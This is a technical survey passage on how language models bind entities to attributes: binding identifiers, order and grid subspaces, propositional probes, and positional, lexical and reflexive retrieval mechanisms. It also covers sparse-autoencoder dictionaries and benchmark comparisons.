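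Strengths could in principle encode pairings as well as order. Give the first object in a scene twice the strength of the second, and list the strengths of red, blue, square and circle:

$$2(\text{red} + \text{square}) + (\text{blue} + \text{circle}) = (2, 1, 2, 1)$$

$$2(\text{red} + \text{circle}) + (\text{blue} + \text{square}) = (2, 1, 1, 2).$$

The same four latents are active in both scenes, but matching equal strengths shows which colour goes with which shape. This is the strongest argument for a plain list of parts, since it needs no composite latents. The method would fail if two objects had the same strength, or if strength also had to represent how vivid the red is. The toy model's code would not be enough here, because it doubles one item within each pair. If two ordered pairs $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ shared an activation, the sum $2a + b + 2c + d$ would be the same as for $(a, d)$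 and $(c, b)$.

A code of this kind also depends on measuring strengths accurately. In the earlier example with overlapping directions, one-pass measurement gave a ratio of 2.5 to 2 instead of 2 to 1. Solving for the sparse code separately on each input might therefore matter more for reading relations than for deciding which features are present.

### When an adjective changes the noun's latents

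All of these repairs assume that the latents for parts stay active when the parts combine. The adjective experiment by Bolik and colleagues, in which 20% to 60% of a noun's latents switched off, casts doubt on that assumption. They had first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 70 known features, where a sufficiently wide autoencoder responded to two features together with nearly the same latents that it used for each one separately. Using an autoencoder therefore doesn't inevitably cause the losses seen in language models.

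Bolik and colleagues then looked at the encoder's values before thresholding. Among lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer, about 80% had a value near zero at the noun, and only a few had a strongly negative one. So the noun's activation had mostly stopped pointing in these latents' directions, without pointing against them. They judged that overlap between the adjective and noun directions was unlikely to explain losses of this size by itself.

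The count of lost latents gives a latent that barely passed its threshold the same weight as one that dominated the activation, so a count weighted by strength might show smaller losses. But once a latent is off, it has no strength left to read. TopK dictionaries had the best directions in the small artificial tests, but they fix the number of active latents, so new latents for "yellow" have to push out some of those for "shovel".

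The noun's latents could be lost because of the dictionary or because of the model. The work on sparse coding shows that an autoencoder can learn wrong directions even when activations are exact sums, and such directions might well be unstable when parts combine. A language model may also compute something about a yellow shovel that is not the sum of what it computes about yellow things and shovels. A better flat dictionary would still lose the noun's latents only in the second case.

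### Position variables in a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, directly compares autoencoder latents with other ways of dividing up an activation. Some of its tasks are multiple-choice questions. One set gives the answer in the prompt (a box is brown; what colour is a box?), and another, ARC Easy, consists of school science questions. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the correct option, from one to four, and then looks up the letter at that position.

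To test for the position variable, the researchers run the model on a second prompt with different option letters and the correct option in a different position. They copy part of the activation from the second prompt into the first. If that part holds the position, the model should answer with the letter at the new position in the first prompt. If it holds the answer itself, the model should give the correct letter from the second prompt. The test distinguishes a pointer from the content it points to, as an experiment on a binding component needs to do.

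The methods differ in how they choose what to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the expected outputs to learn a subspace, adjusting its directions until copying them has the intended effect. For autoencoder latents, the researchers took public dictionaries and used the same kind of supervision only to select which latents to copy. They selected neurons (the individual coordinates of the activation) and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) in the same way. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for the colour questions. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model gave the expected output for the position variable, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

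| Task and model | DAS subspace | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions, Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) |
| Colour questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) |
| ARC Easy, Gemma 2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) |
| ARC Easy, Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) |

DAS scored 19 to 26 points higher than the latents on average, but this comparison somewhat favours DAS, which can learn directions for the task while a dictionary's directions are fixed. The comparison with neurons is fairer, and the latents still scored 8 to 14 points lower. On the colour questions, copying the whole activation reached 77% for Gemma and 68% for Llama at the best layer, while the latents reached 65% for both.

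Graded strengths can't explain this result, since the procedure copies each latent's actual strength. Scarce data doesn't seem to be the main reason either. The colour questions have only 110 training examples, which is few for choosing among thousands of latents, but ARC Easy has 2,251 and the gaps are similar. Part of the position information may lie in the reconstruction error, which no selection of latents can capture.

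The latents also trailed the neurons when the target was the answer letter, by 6 to 12 points on average. At the best layer, they reached 89% to 99% for the letter but never more than 70% for the position. The letter is an easier target, since copying the whole activation at the best layer moved it every time on the colour questions. Still, these dictionaries did much worse at isolating the pointer than the content.

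The later shared task adds no evidence about improved dictionaries, because the only team to enter this part of it submitted two nonlinear extensions of DAS instead. One of them raised the average position score on the colour questions from 77% to 81% for Llama, and from 78% to 81% for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. The public dictionaries in the benchmark used neither input-by-input sparse coding nor a penalty on composites, so their scores show how well current flat dictionaries perform but not how much these changes would help.

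## Binding identifiers and order subspaces in language models

In Mueller and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks, the model computes the position of the right answer and then retrieves what is there. Feng and Steinhardt propose that large language models represent ordinary facts in much the same way. They hypothesize that the activation at a word holds the word's content plus an abstract identifier, and that the members of a pair have matching identifiers. If so, a dictionary needs latents for the contents and a few more for the identifiers, but none for the pairs.

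### Content plus an identifier

In their main task, a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. It then asks which city one of them lives in. The names are the entities, the countries are the attributes, and the pairs have numbers $k$ starting from 0. The hypothesis is that two binding functions, $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ for entities and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ for attributes, capture everything in these activations that affects the answer. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute whose number matches his. In the additive version of the hypothesis,

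$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

where $f$ is the content and $b$ is the identifier. The vectors $b_E(0)$ and $b_A(0)$ don't have to be equal, as long as the model can match them.

Feng and Steinhardt first tested two predictions that don't depend on addition, mainly using the language model LLaMA-30b. One is factorizability, meaning that all the relevant information about an item is in that item's own activations. If a second prompt begins with Carol and Italy, copying its activations at "Italy" over those at "France" should make the model answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. These edits had the predicted effect. When the researchers copied the activations at both the name and the country, the model answered "Rome" for Carol, and for Alice it spread its probability about evenly over the candidates. They held the activations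 at the other names and countries fixed, so the edits could not work by changing those.

The other prediction is position independence. The models in the study feed token positions into attention separately from the activations, so Feng and Steinhardt could make attention treat Alice's activations as if they were in Bob's position, and vice versa. If the model matched items by location, this swap would have reversed its answers. Swapping the names changed almost nothing, and swapping the countries had a small effect, which seems to come from a general preference for later countries. So the lookup does not depend on where the items are. However, the model computed the activations before the researchers moved them, so it could have used the original order to choose the identifiers.

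### What each swap predicts

The additive version allows a more precise edit that changes an item's identifier and leaves its content alone. Only differences between identifiers are measurable, because adding a constant vector to every $b_A(k)$ and subtracting it from every $f_A(a)$ would leave the sums unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt therefore estimated

$$\Delta_A(1) = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

by averaging the activations of countries in the second pair over 500 samples and subtracting the average for countries in the first pair. Any country can appear in either pair, so the contents cancel out. They estimated $\Delta_E(1)$ from the names in the same way.

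Adding $\Delta_A(1)$ to the activations at "France" and subtracting it from those at "Thailand" should swap the identifiers of the two countries. Alice would then share identifier 0 with Thailand instead of France, so the model should answer "Bangkok" for Alice. Swapping the identifiers of the names should have the same effect, and doing both swaps should restore the original answers. The last column of the table shows how often the model still preferred the original answer.

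| Identifiers swapped | Alice, Bob | France, Thailand | Predicted answer for Alice | Predicted answer for Bob | Original answer kept (first, second name) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Paris | Bangkok | 99%, 100% |
| Countries | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Bangkok | Paris | 0%, 3% |
| Names | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Bangkok | Paris | 0%, 1% |
| Both | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Paris | Bangkok | 97%, 99% |

This is strong causal evidence. The accuracy measure compares only the two candidates in the prompt, so an edit that only damaged the activations would bring it to about 50%. Scores near zero mean the model almost always preferred the other candidate. General damage would also make the recovery after a double swap hard to explain. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

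The model seems to compare identifiers by distance within a continuous subspace rather than use a fixed set of labels. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs the same identifier, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added other vectors from the plane containing the identifiers for the first three pairs. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two pairs received similar vectors and was consistently high when the vectors were far apart. Combinations with negative coefficients also worked.

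Identifiers also transfer between tasks to some extent. With three pairs per prompt, Feng and Steinhardt erased the identifiers in the capitals task and replaced them with difference vectors measured on other tasks. Vectors from the capitals task itself gave 88% accuracy, compared with 33% for chance. Vectors from prompts that list all the names before any country gave 87%, those from a task about fruits 80%, those from a task about coloured shapes 71%, and those from a task with attributes several tokens long only 47%. The swaps worked on most tasks in the Pythia and LLaMA model families, and more reliably in larger models. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task where the model binds items by a different mechanism.

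### A direction for order of mention

These experiments don't show what an identifier represents. The first pair always has identifier 0 and the second has identifier 1, so the identifier could be a count. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction in activation space that fits this reading. Their prompts list seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on) and end with "Box Z contains the". They applied principal component analysis to the activations at the box's letter in this last phrase, taken from 1,000 prompts. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the first component increased steadily with the box's position in the list.

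Dai and colleagues then moved the activation at "Z" along this direction in equal steps. One step should change the model's answer to the second object, two steps to the third, and so on. For the prompt above, which continues with a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, the answers after one to six steps were stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, with map repeated in place of coat. Dai and colleagues attribute such errors to each order number covering a range of values, so a fixed step can stop short of the next range or jump over it. Across six sentence templates, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps matching its place in the list. They report similar results for Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Pythia models.

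This direction seems to track the order of the boxes rather than the location of a token in the prompt. Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of various lengths before the list, which moves every box without changing the order. The value along the first component had a high correlation with order and almost none with filler length. They also padded the prompts so that boxes with different order numbers sat at the same token position, and the order direction was still visible.

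Another control raises doubt about calling this a binding component. Dai and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that nothing was in any box (e.g. "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E") but kept the objects and boxes in the same order. Objects and boxes with the same order number still had similar values on the first component, and the correlation was only slightly lower than before. The model therefore appears to number the items in a list even when there is nothing to bind. It can use those numbers to retrieve the right object when the order of objects matches the order of boxes, as it did in the main experiments.

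The study also used prompts with several objects in one box. On the first component, objects were still generally closer to their own box than to other boxes, and distance on this component identified related pairs better than distance on other components did. That could be a sign of real binding, but order alone might produce it, because objects in the first box still come earlier than objects in the last. The study edited only the final phrase, which holds the pointer for the lookup, so the experiments do not show how the items in the list carry their numbers.

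### Reading out whole propositions

A more demanding use for a binding component is to read facts out of a model's activations. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) presents a method that does this for short texts about two people. Each text gives each person's country, occupation and favourite food, for a total of six propositions such as "Greg works as a nurse". The model was Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

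The method needs a measure of how strongly two activations are bound. To find one, Feng and colleagues start from prompts with two names and two countries and erase the binding by moving both identifiers to their midpoint. They then add a small vector $x$ to the first name and subtract it from the second, and do the same to the countries with another small vector $y$. Let $F(x,y)$ be the model's average probability of giving the correct country. Changing only the names should do little, since neither country matches one name better than the other, and the same goes for changing only the countries. Changing both can restore the binding if $x$ and $y$ move the right name and country towards matching identifiers. For small changes, then,

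$$F(x,y) \approx F(0,0) + x^{\top} H y, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\, \partial y_j}.$$

The matrix $H$ is part of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $F$. Its singular value decomposition, $H = USV^{\top}$, ranks pairs of directions by how much they affect binding when they change together. The top $k$ columns of $U$ span the binding subspace on the names' side. For two activations $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ at layer 15, the binding strength is

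$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^{\top}\, U_{(k)} S_{(k)}^2 U_{(k)}^{\top}\, Z_t.$$

Swapping only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions between two names made the model swap their countries. Feng and colleagues computed this subspace from prompts with two people and tested it on different names and countries. It also worked in prompts with three people, including for swaps between the second and third. A random subspace could not swap the binding without also swapping the content. Distributed alignment search, the best method in Mueller and colleagues' position tests, worked for the first two people but failed to swap the second with the third.

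The method reads out a text in two steps. Linear probes first identify the names, countries, foods and occupations among the tokens. Then, for each country, food or occupation, the method chooses the name with the highest binding strength. The number of content probes grows with the vocabulary rather than with the number of possible propositions.

Feng and colleagues trained the content probes on template sentences, then tested the method on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact. Exact match is the share of texts with all six propositions right and no extra ones. Overlap is the number of propositions in both the answer and the truth, divided by the number in either.

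| Text | Probes, exact match | Probes, overlap | Questions, exact match | Questions, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

Most of the errors on harder texts seem to come from the content probes. The probes for names, foods, countries and occupations found the full set of correct values in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of the stories. If their errors are independent, all four are right in about 68% of stories, so mistakes in binding would explain only 13 points of the shortfall. The same calculation for the Spanish texts gives 35%, compared with a measured exact match of 26%.

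The choice of subspace strongly affected the results. With a subspace from distributed alignment search, overlap fell to 0.35 even on the template sentences. A random subspace gave 0.33 there, which is the score for finding every item but attaching half of them to the wrong person. The comparison is imperfect because the alternatives used an ordinary inner product, while the Hessian method also weights its directions by importance. Still, it shows that a subspace can pass a swap test on two entities and be almost useless for reading out which person has which item.

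Feng and colleagues also tested cases where the model's answers don't reflect the text. When they put "Always answer the opposite." before the template sentences, exact match fell to 7% for the model's answers to questions but stayed at 98% for the probes. After they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers in Spanish, its answers had no overlap with the truth, while the probes' overlap was 0.68. In a third test, the text gave two people's occupations and genders, and the model's answers tended to follow stereotypes, while the probes more often followed the text. These results suggest that the pairings survive in the activations when something later in the network distorts the answer, but the evidence that the model uses the subspace comes from the swaps.

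### Order or meaning

A prompt can separate order from binding by listing attributes in the reverse order of their entities. One template used by Feng and colleagues introduces Alice and Bob as friends, then places "the latter" in Germany and "the former" in France. An identifier that encoded only the order of names and countries would match Alice with Germany every time and score 0% exact match. Random binding would score 25%. The probes scored 44%, compared with near-perfect results on templates that kept the usual order.

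In 78% of the failures, the probes attached both countries to the same person. The remaining failures, about 12% of all prompts, must mostly be the full reversals that pure order predicts. Random binding would produce a full reversal 25% of the time, so the subspace contains information about who lives where, but order interferes with it. When Feng and colleagues required each country to go to a different person, exact match rose to 76%.

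Some of this interference probably comes from the model rather than the probes. On the sentence pattern "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France", the model answered questions very poorly, in part because it tended to name Alice as both the first and the second person in the text. The probes did about as well on this pattern as on the other reversed template. Increasing the distance between a name and its country with long phrases did not change the probes' accuracy.

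These results are compatible with those of Dai and colleagues. The identifier could start as an order number that a name receives when it first appears. A word such as "latter" could then receive the number of the person it refers to, and the model could copy that number to "Germany". Feng and colleagues saw signs of this, since "the former" and "the latter" had high binding strength with the right names in either order. On this account the number is arbitrary, and copying it binds the name to the country. Separate counts of names and countries that happened to match would give the same answers on most of the prompts in these studies, and only reversed or irregular prompts can distinguish the two mechanisms.

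jackransome's *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a preliminary blog post on the model Qwen3-14B, shows that the order information that is easiest to find may not be what the model uses. Its prompts introduce two to six people who each fill a container with a drink, and then ask about one of them. Linear probes on the name tokens recovered a person's place in the order 98% of the time. The author took the three main directions from those probes and swapped that part of the activation between two names, and the answers did not change at any layer tested. Training a different three-dimensional subspace specifically to swap the answers worked on 86% of held-out prompts.

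At the last token before the answer, the same training produced a subspace where the swap worked 88% of the time. In that subspace, the order numbers lay along a curve whose shape changed with the number of people in the prompt. If that holds up, a single straight direction for order is too simple, at least in this model. Each item may also have more than one number. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid of entity and relation indices. Order is only one possible cue for retrieval, since lexical and reflexive mechanisms rely on the content of the items instead.

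### Identifiers in networks trained from scratch

The studies above examined language models that had already been trained, so researchers could not easily vary the training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to see when identifiers appear. Each prompt in their binding task consists of two entity–attribute pairs and a query. For example, the right answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The actual prompts use arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of about 20,000, with new pairings each time.

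To intervene on a query about the first entity, they subtracted the average activation for queries about first entities and added the average for queries about second entities. They computed these averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half. An edit counted as a success only if the network's new answer was exactly the other entity's attribute. The success rate was 100% in both a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small and a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention that receives all the tokens at once.

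These networks must handle new combinations, because five million training prompts contain at most ten million of the roughly 400 million pairs that the vocabulary allows if any token can fill either role. Nearly every pair in a randomly drawn test prompt would therefore be new, so latents for whole pairs could not account for the result.

The identifiers depended on varied training data. The success rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. It also fell from 100% to 44% when every token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. The 44% figure may exaggerate the change, because Li and Webb may have measured success on prompts that reversed the tokens' roles, as they did in a related experiment. If so, the inputs were also unfamiliar to the network.

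In a related experiment, Li and Webb gave a network an example of an abstract pattern, such as "x y y" or "x y x", and had it complete a new sequence in the same pattern. They swapped the average activations for the two patterns and counted how often the answer switched. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, the network answered well but switched only 5% of the time. With ten patterns, it switched 95% of the time. Networks with small vocabularies eventually developed switchable representations, but long after they had learned to answer correctly. A network can therefore perform well without using abstract identifiers, and it can change its method during training.

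In the binding task, the identifiers stand for order. Li and Webb compared prompts like "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice", where the right answer is "friendly" both times. When they copied the output of certain first-layer attention heads at the query from the first prompt into the second, the network's answer shifted towards "tall", because the copied signal pointed to the first pair, which contains "tall" in the second prompt. Since every prompt has the same five slots, a network can solve the task with identifiers for "first" and "second". The study therefore supports reusable pointers but cannot show whether the networks would bind correctly when order and meaning conflict.

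### As a dictionary structure

With the 60 names and 16 countries used by Feng and colleagues, a separate latent for every name-country pair would require 960 latents. For prompts with two pairs, role-specific latents, such as "Alice in the first pair", would number 152, while separating contents from identifiers would require 76 latents for the contents and at most four for the identifiers. Each additional pair in the prompt would add 76 latents to the role-specific scheme and two to the scheme with separate identifiers.

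A flat dictionary could in principle represent a token's content and its binding identifier, because "Alice" and "first pair" are two directions that add together. But it would not compare identifiers across tokens. Someone reading the latents at "Alice" and "France" has to know that two of them are identifiers and that they match. This is harder because $b_E(0)$ and $b_A(0)$ can be different vectors, and because a flat dictionary might split the continuous subspace into many latents for nearby points. A dictionary that treated the whole subspace as one unit, together with a distance measure like that of Feng and colleagues, would be closer to what the model seems to use.

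Additive identifiers also work only while the items stay at separate tokens. Give red and square identifier 0, give blue and circle identifier 1, and add everything into one pooled vector. The total is

$$f(\text{red}) + f(\text{square}) + f(\text{blue}) + f(\text{circle}) + 2b(0) + 2b(1),$$

and it is the same for a red circle and a blue square. This structure is therefore no help with image or sentence embeddings.

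Wattenberg and Viégas's worry that identifiers might be effectively random, and so undetectable by dictionaries, looks too pessimistic for these models. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would cancel out a random identifier, but Feng and Steinhardt's averages worked, so the first pair must get roughly the same vector every time. An identifier tied to order is less impressive as abstract binding, but a dictionary should learn it more easily.

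None of these studies recovered the identifier with a sparse autoencoder or any other unsupervised dictionary. Feng and Steinhardt needed to know which pair each item belonged to, and the Hessian method also needed the correct answers. Dai and colleagues came closest. They used principal component analysis, which needs no labels, and got similar results with independent component analysis, another unsupervised method. But they applied both to one chosen token in prompts that differed in little besides the order and identity of the items, so order was sure to stand out. In ordinary text, many other things vary more. The weak results of public autoencoders on the position pointer in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark are also discouraging.

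Sparsity may be part of the difficulty. An activation for a name in a list always contains both a content and an identifier, and a single latent for "Alice in the first pair" is sparser than one latent for each. A fair test would train a dictionary on varied text, search it for latents that follow order of mention across many different names, and swap those latents between two entities in a prompt where order and meaning conflict. If the model then exchanged the two entities' attributes, the dictionary would have found a binding component without labels for which items belonged together.

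## A grid of entity and relation indices, and retrieval by several mechanisms at once

Most of the prompts that revealed binding identifiers contain two or three pairs and ask about one kind of fact. Ordinary text is harder for two reasons. A person can have a birthplace, a home and a least favourite city, so a number for the person doesn't specify which city is meant. A long text may also mention so many people that the model has trouble distinguishing their numbers. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui extend their work on order of mention to the first problem and find a second index that represents the relation. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) study the second problem in *Mixing Mechanisms* and find that models also retrieve answers in two ways that don't depend on order.

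### Two indices for each attribute

The texts in the grid study describe three entities with four attributes each. In one text, a boot is manufactured in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India, and a radio and a chair have the same four kinds of attributes. Each attribute has an entity index $e$ and a relation index $r$, which number the entities and relations in the order they first appear. If the radio is exported to France, "France" has the indices $(2, 3)$. The researchers built texts like this in five domains, including cities and jobs, and had a language model rewrite them as 1,000 short narratives per domain.

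They used partial least squares to look for the indices in the activations. Unlike principal component analysis, this method uses labels, here $e$ and $r$, and finds the directions along which activations and labels vary together. This gives a matrix $W$ that reduces the activation $h$ at an attribute's token to a few numbers $Wh$, from which a linear formula predicts both indices.

In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the fit was best around layer 15 of 32 and was near perfect with two to five components, beyond which it improved little. The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted on the first two components, with attributes of the same entity lined up in one direction and attributes with the same relation in another. Results for Qwen3-8B were similar. Since the method uses the indices as labels, the grid shows that the indices are easy to read from the activations, but not that the model uses them.

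### Moving attributes around the grid

To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers asked questions by example. If the text says Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, the prompt ends "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" A direct question about where Jose lives would repeat words from the text, so the model might just continue the matching phrase. In the proposed mechanism, the model takes the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", combines them at the last token, and looks for the attribute with the same two indices.

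One experiment mapped the plane of the first two components. The researchers sampled 10,000 points across it. For every attribute in 50 texts, they moved the attribute's activation towards these points and recorded the model's score for that attribute as the answer. Each attribute's score peaked in its own region and fell off smoothly outside it, which divided the plane into cells, one for each pair of indices. Some cells were missing in some domains, apparently because two dimensions were too few to separate them.

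Pushing activations along directions in the grid's subspace reduced accuracy, and stronger pushes reduced it more. As a control, pushing them along random directions had little or no effect. This is modest evidence, because an activation here has 4,096 dimensions, and a few random directions will mostly miss anything the model uses. Other directions with high variance would have been a stricter control.

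Steering the indices was more informative because it should produce a particular wrong answer. Suppose the text says a table was manufactured in Australia, and a brush was manufactured in China and designed in France. The question gives "table to Australia" as its example and asks about the brush, so the answer is China. Moving the activation at "Australia" in the question from relation index 1 to 2 should change the answer to France. The shift was the average difference between neighbouring indices. In both models and all five domains, it lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the predicted one. Shifting the entity index on the queried entity, or either index at the last token, worked in the same way. The researchers report average scores rather than how often the answer changed, and they searched for a good edit strength, so it isn't clear how reliable the control is.

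The question format may also matter. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes an effect of position in Gemma models that mostly disappeared when the prompt contained two worked examples. The grid study's questions always include one worked example, so the model might behave differently when asked where Jose lives without one.

The grid method compares well with the Hessian method of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt at reading out bindings from the same kind of texts about occupations and genders. When the text went against a stereotype, the grid method found the right person 94% of the time, compared with about 83% for the Hessian method. When the text followed the stereotype, the grid method scored 95% and the Hessian method about 93%. The researchers estimated the Hessian figures from a bar chart and trained their own projection on the same sentence template,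 though with different words.

### Position, meaning and transfer between domains

In the basic texts, every entity's attributes come in the same order, so the relation index could just be an attribute's position in its description. To test this, the researchers shuffled or removed attributes of the second and third entities but kept the first entity's description unchanged. A projection trained on the altered texts still predicted the indices in the original ones, and vice versa, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of around 0.8. So the index mostly depends on the relation, not on where it appears in later descriptions. Fits also stayed high, at about 0.95, across 13 patterns in which different entities had different subsets of the relations.

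A further test suggests that the grid encodes some meaning as well as order. Each text linked a person to four jobs through two groups of relations with similar meanings. In one version, the person "works as" and "serves as" the first two but "hates" and "dislikes" the last two. In other versions, the meaning changed after the first or third job. In the grid's subspace, attributes with similar relations had similar vectors, and the boundary between the groups moved to where the meaning changed. This pattern was much less clear in a random projection. The relation coordinate is therefore more than a count, and it may not clearly separate two relations that mean nearly the same thing.

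The evidence for transfer between domains is weaker. A projection trained on one domain often predicted the indices poorly in another. The researchers corrected for this by adding a translation vector to the activations,

$$\Delta_{2 \to 1}^{(e,r)} = \bar{h}_1^{(e,r)} - \bar{h}_2^{(e,r)},$$

where $\bar{h}_1^{(e,r)}$ is the average activation in domain 1 for attributes with indices $(e, r)$. This improved the fit, and they conclude that the domains share a consistent structure. But there is a separate vector for each cell, so anyone applying it must already know the indices. Adding it also moves the average of each cell in domain 2 exactly onto the average of the same cell in domain 1, which would improve the fit even if the two domains arranged their cells in unrelated ways. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors may contain index information, and in some cases the vector alone predicted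 the indices better than the uncorrected activation did. One vector for each pair of domains would be a fairer test.

### Counting facts instead of people

The question gives better evidence for transfer than the attributes do. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) measured how the activation at the last token changes when a question asks about the second fact in a list instead of the first, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average to the activation for a question about a new list of four facts should make the model answer from a different fact. Across all switches between the four, this worked 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B, and almost never with random vectors of the same length. After rescaling, a vector measured on facts about eating worked about as well for facts about jobs, pets or instruments as vectors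 measured on those facts.

However, Zhou's results don't fit a grid of entities and relations very well. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. When a question was about someone like Carol, the activation was closer to the pattern for the fact's position than to the pattern for the name's position in 96% to 99% of cases, so the model seems to count facts rather than names.

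Another experiment used a grid of two people and two relations (Alice and Bob each eat one thing and carry another). Zhou measured the vectors for switching person or relation with the facts grouped by person, then tested them with the facts in two other orders. In one of these, Alice still comes before Bob and eating before carrying, so every fact keeps its two indices. If the model used a grid, the old vectors should still work there. Over both orders, the old vector for switching from Alice to Bob succeeded 9% of the time in Qwen, compared with 70% for the vector chosen by the facts' new places in the list. For switching between relations, the figures were 23% and 62%. Gemma showed the same pattern with lower success rates, while in Llama most of these edits failed with either vector.

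The two studies may cover different parts of the lookup. The grid appears at the attribute tokens and in questions asked by example, where the model has to work out the relation. Zhou's questions name the relation and the person directly, which may let the model find the right fact first and then use its place in the list. When a text describes one entity after another with the same four relations, the two accounts are also hard to tell apart by order alone, because the fact for entity $e$ and relation $r$ is at place $4(e - 1) + r$.

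Zhou did find a different grid, formed by the fact a question is about and the role it asks for. In a fact such as "Alice loves Bob", the role is either the person who loves or the person who is loved. A separate average for every combination of fact and role explained 82% of the variance between questions in Qwen, and a sum of one term for the fact and one for the role explained 77%. The code is therefore mostly additive, with a small part specific to each combination.

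### Three ways to find the same answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for which different retrieval mechanisms give different answers. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the original prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer. The model's new answer depends on what the copied activation contains.

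| Mechanism | What the copied activation specifies | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | The item "pie" itself | pie |
| No effect | Nothing that changes the lookup | tea |

The positional mechanism is the one from the earlier studies of order. The lexical mechanism is the most intuitive, since it looks for the item that goes with the name in the question. The reflexive mechanism makes sense because a transformer's attention only looks backwards. When the model reads "tea", it can copy "Tim" into that token, but it can't go back and copy "tea" into "Tim", so it can't later find the name by searching for a copy of "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model instead copies a pointer to Tim from the token "tea" into the question, then follows it back to the name.

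Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the reflexive signal is just the finished answer by using a second prompt whose answer was "cod", a word that appears nowhere in the original prompt. If the copied activation already contained the answer, the model should output "cod". It didn't when they copied the activation at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So at the usual layer, the activation holds something that the model still has to find in the prompt.

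### How the mixture shifts

With twenty groups of entities in a prompt, the positional mechanism dominated only at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups near the predicted position, as if position were represented only roughly. Zhou's measurements offer a geometric explanation. The vectors for later places in a list lie closer together, and edits work less well where the vectors are crowded.

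Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with every list length from 3 to 20 groups, and the middle positions became less reliable as the number of groups grew. The pattern was nearly the same when they padded shorter lists with filler sentences to match the length of the longest prompts, so the number of items matters more than the number of tokens. This explains why the positional account looked nearly complete in earlier studies, which mostly used two or three pairs.

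For groups in the middle, the mechanism that takes over depends on the answer's position within its group. The models relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in the group and on the reflexive mechanism when it came first. Both contributed when it came second of three. This pattern held in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With up to 10,000 tokens of filler in total between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became even less precise for early items.

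The balance also depends on a model's architecture. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran these tests on 22 models in *Shifting Mechanisms*. Thirteen of them use rotary position embeddings in every attention layer, so their attention scores depend directly on the distance between tokens. The other nine, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, vary this encoding between layers or leave it out of some. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all thirteen models that use rotary embeddings throughout, and in none of the other nine. Among answers that matched one of the mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4. These shares exclude answers that narrowly missed the right position, so they probably understate how much position matters.

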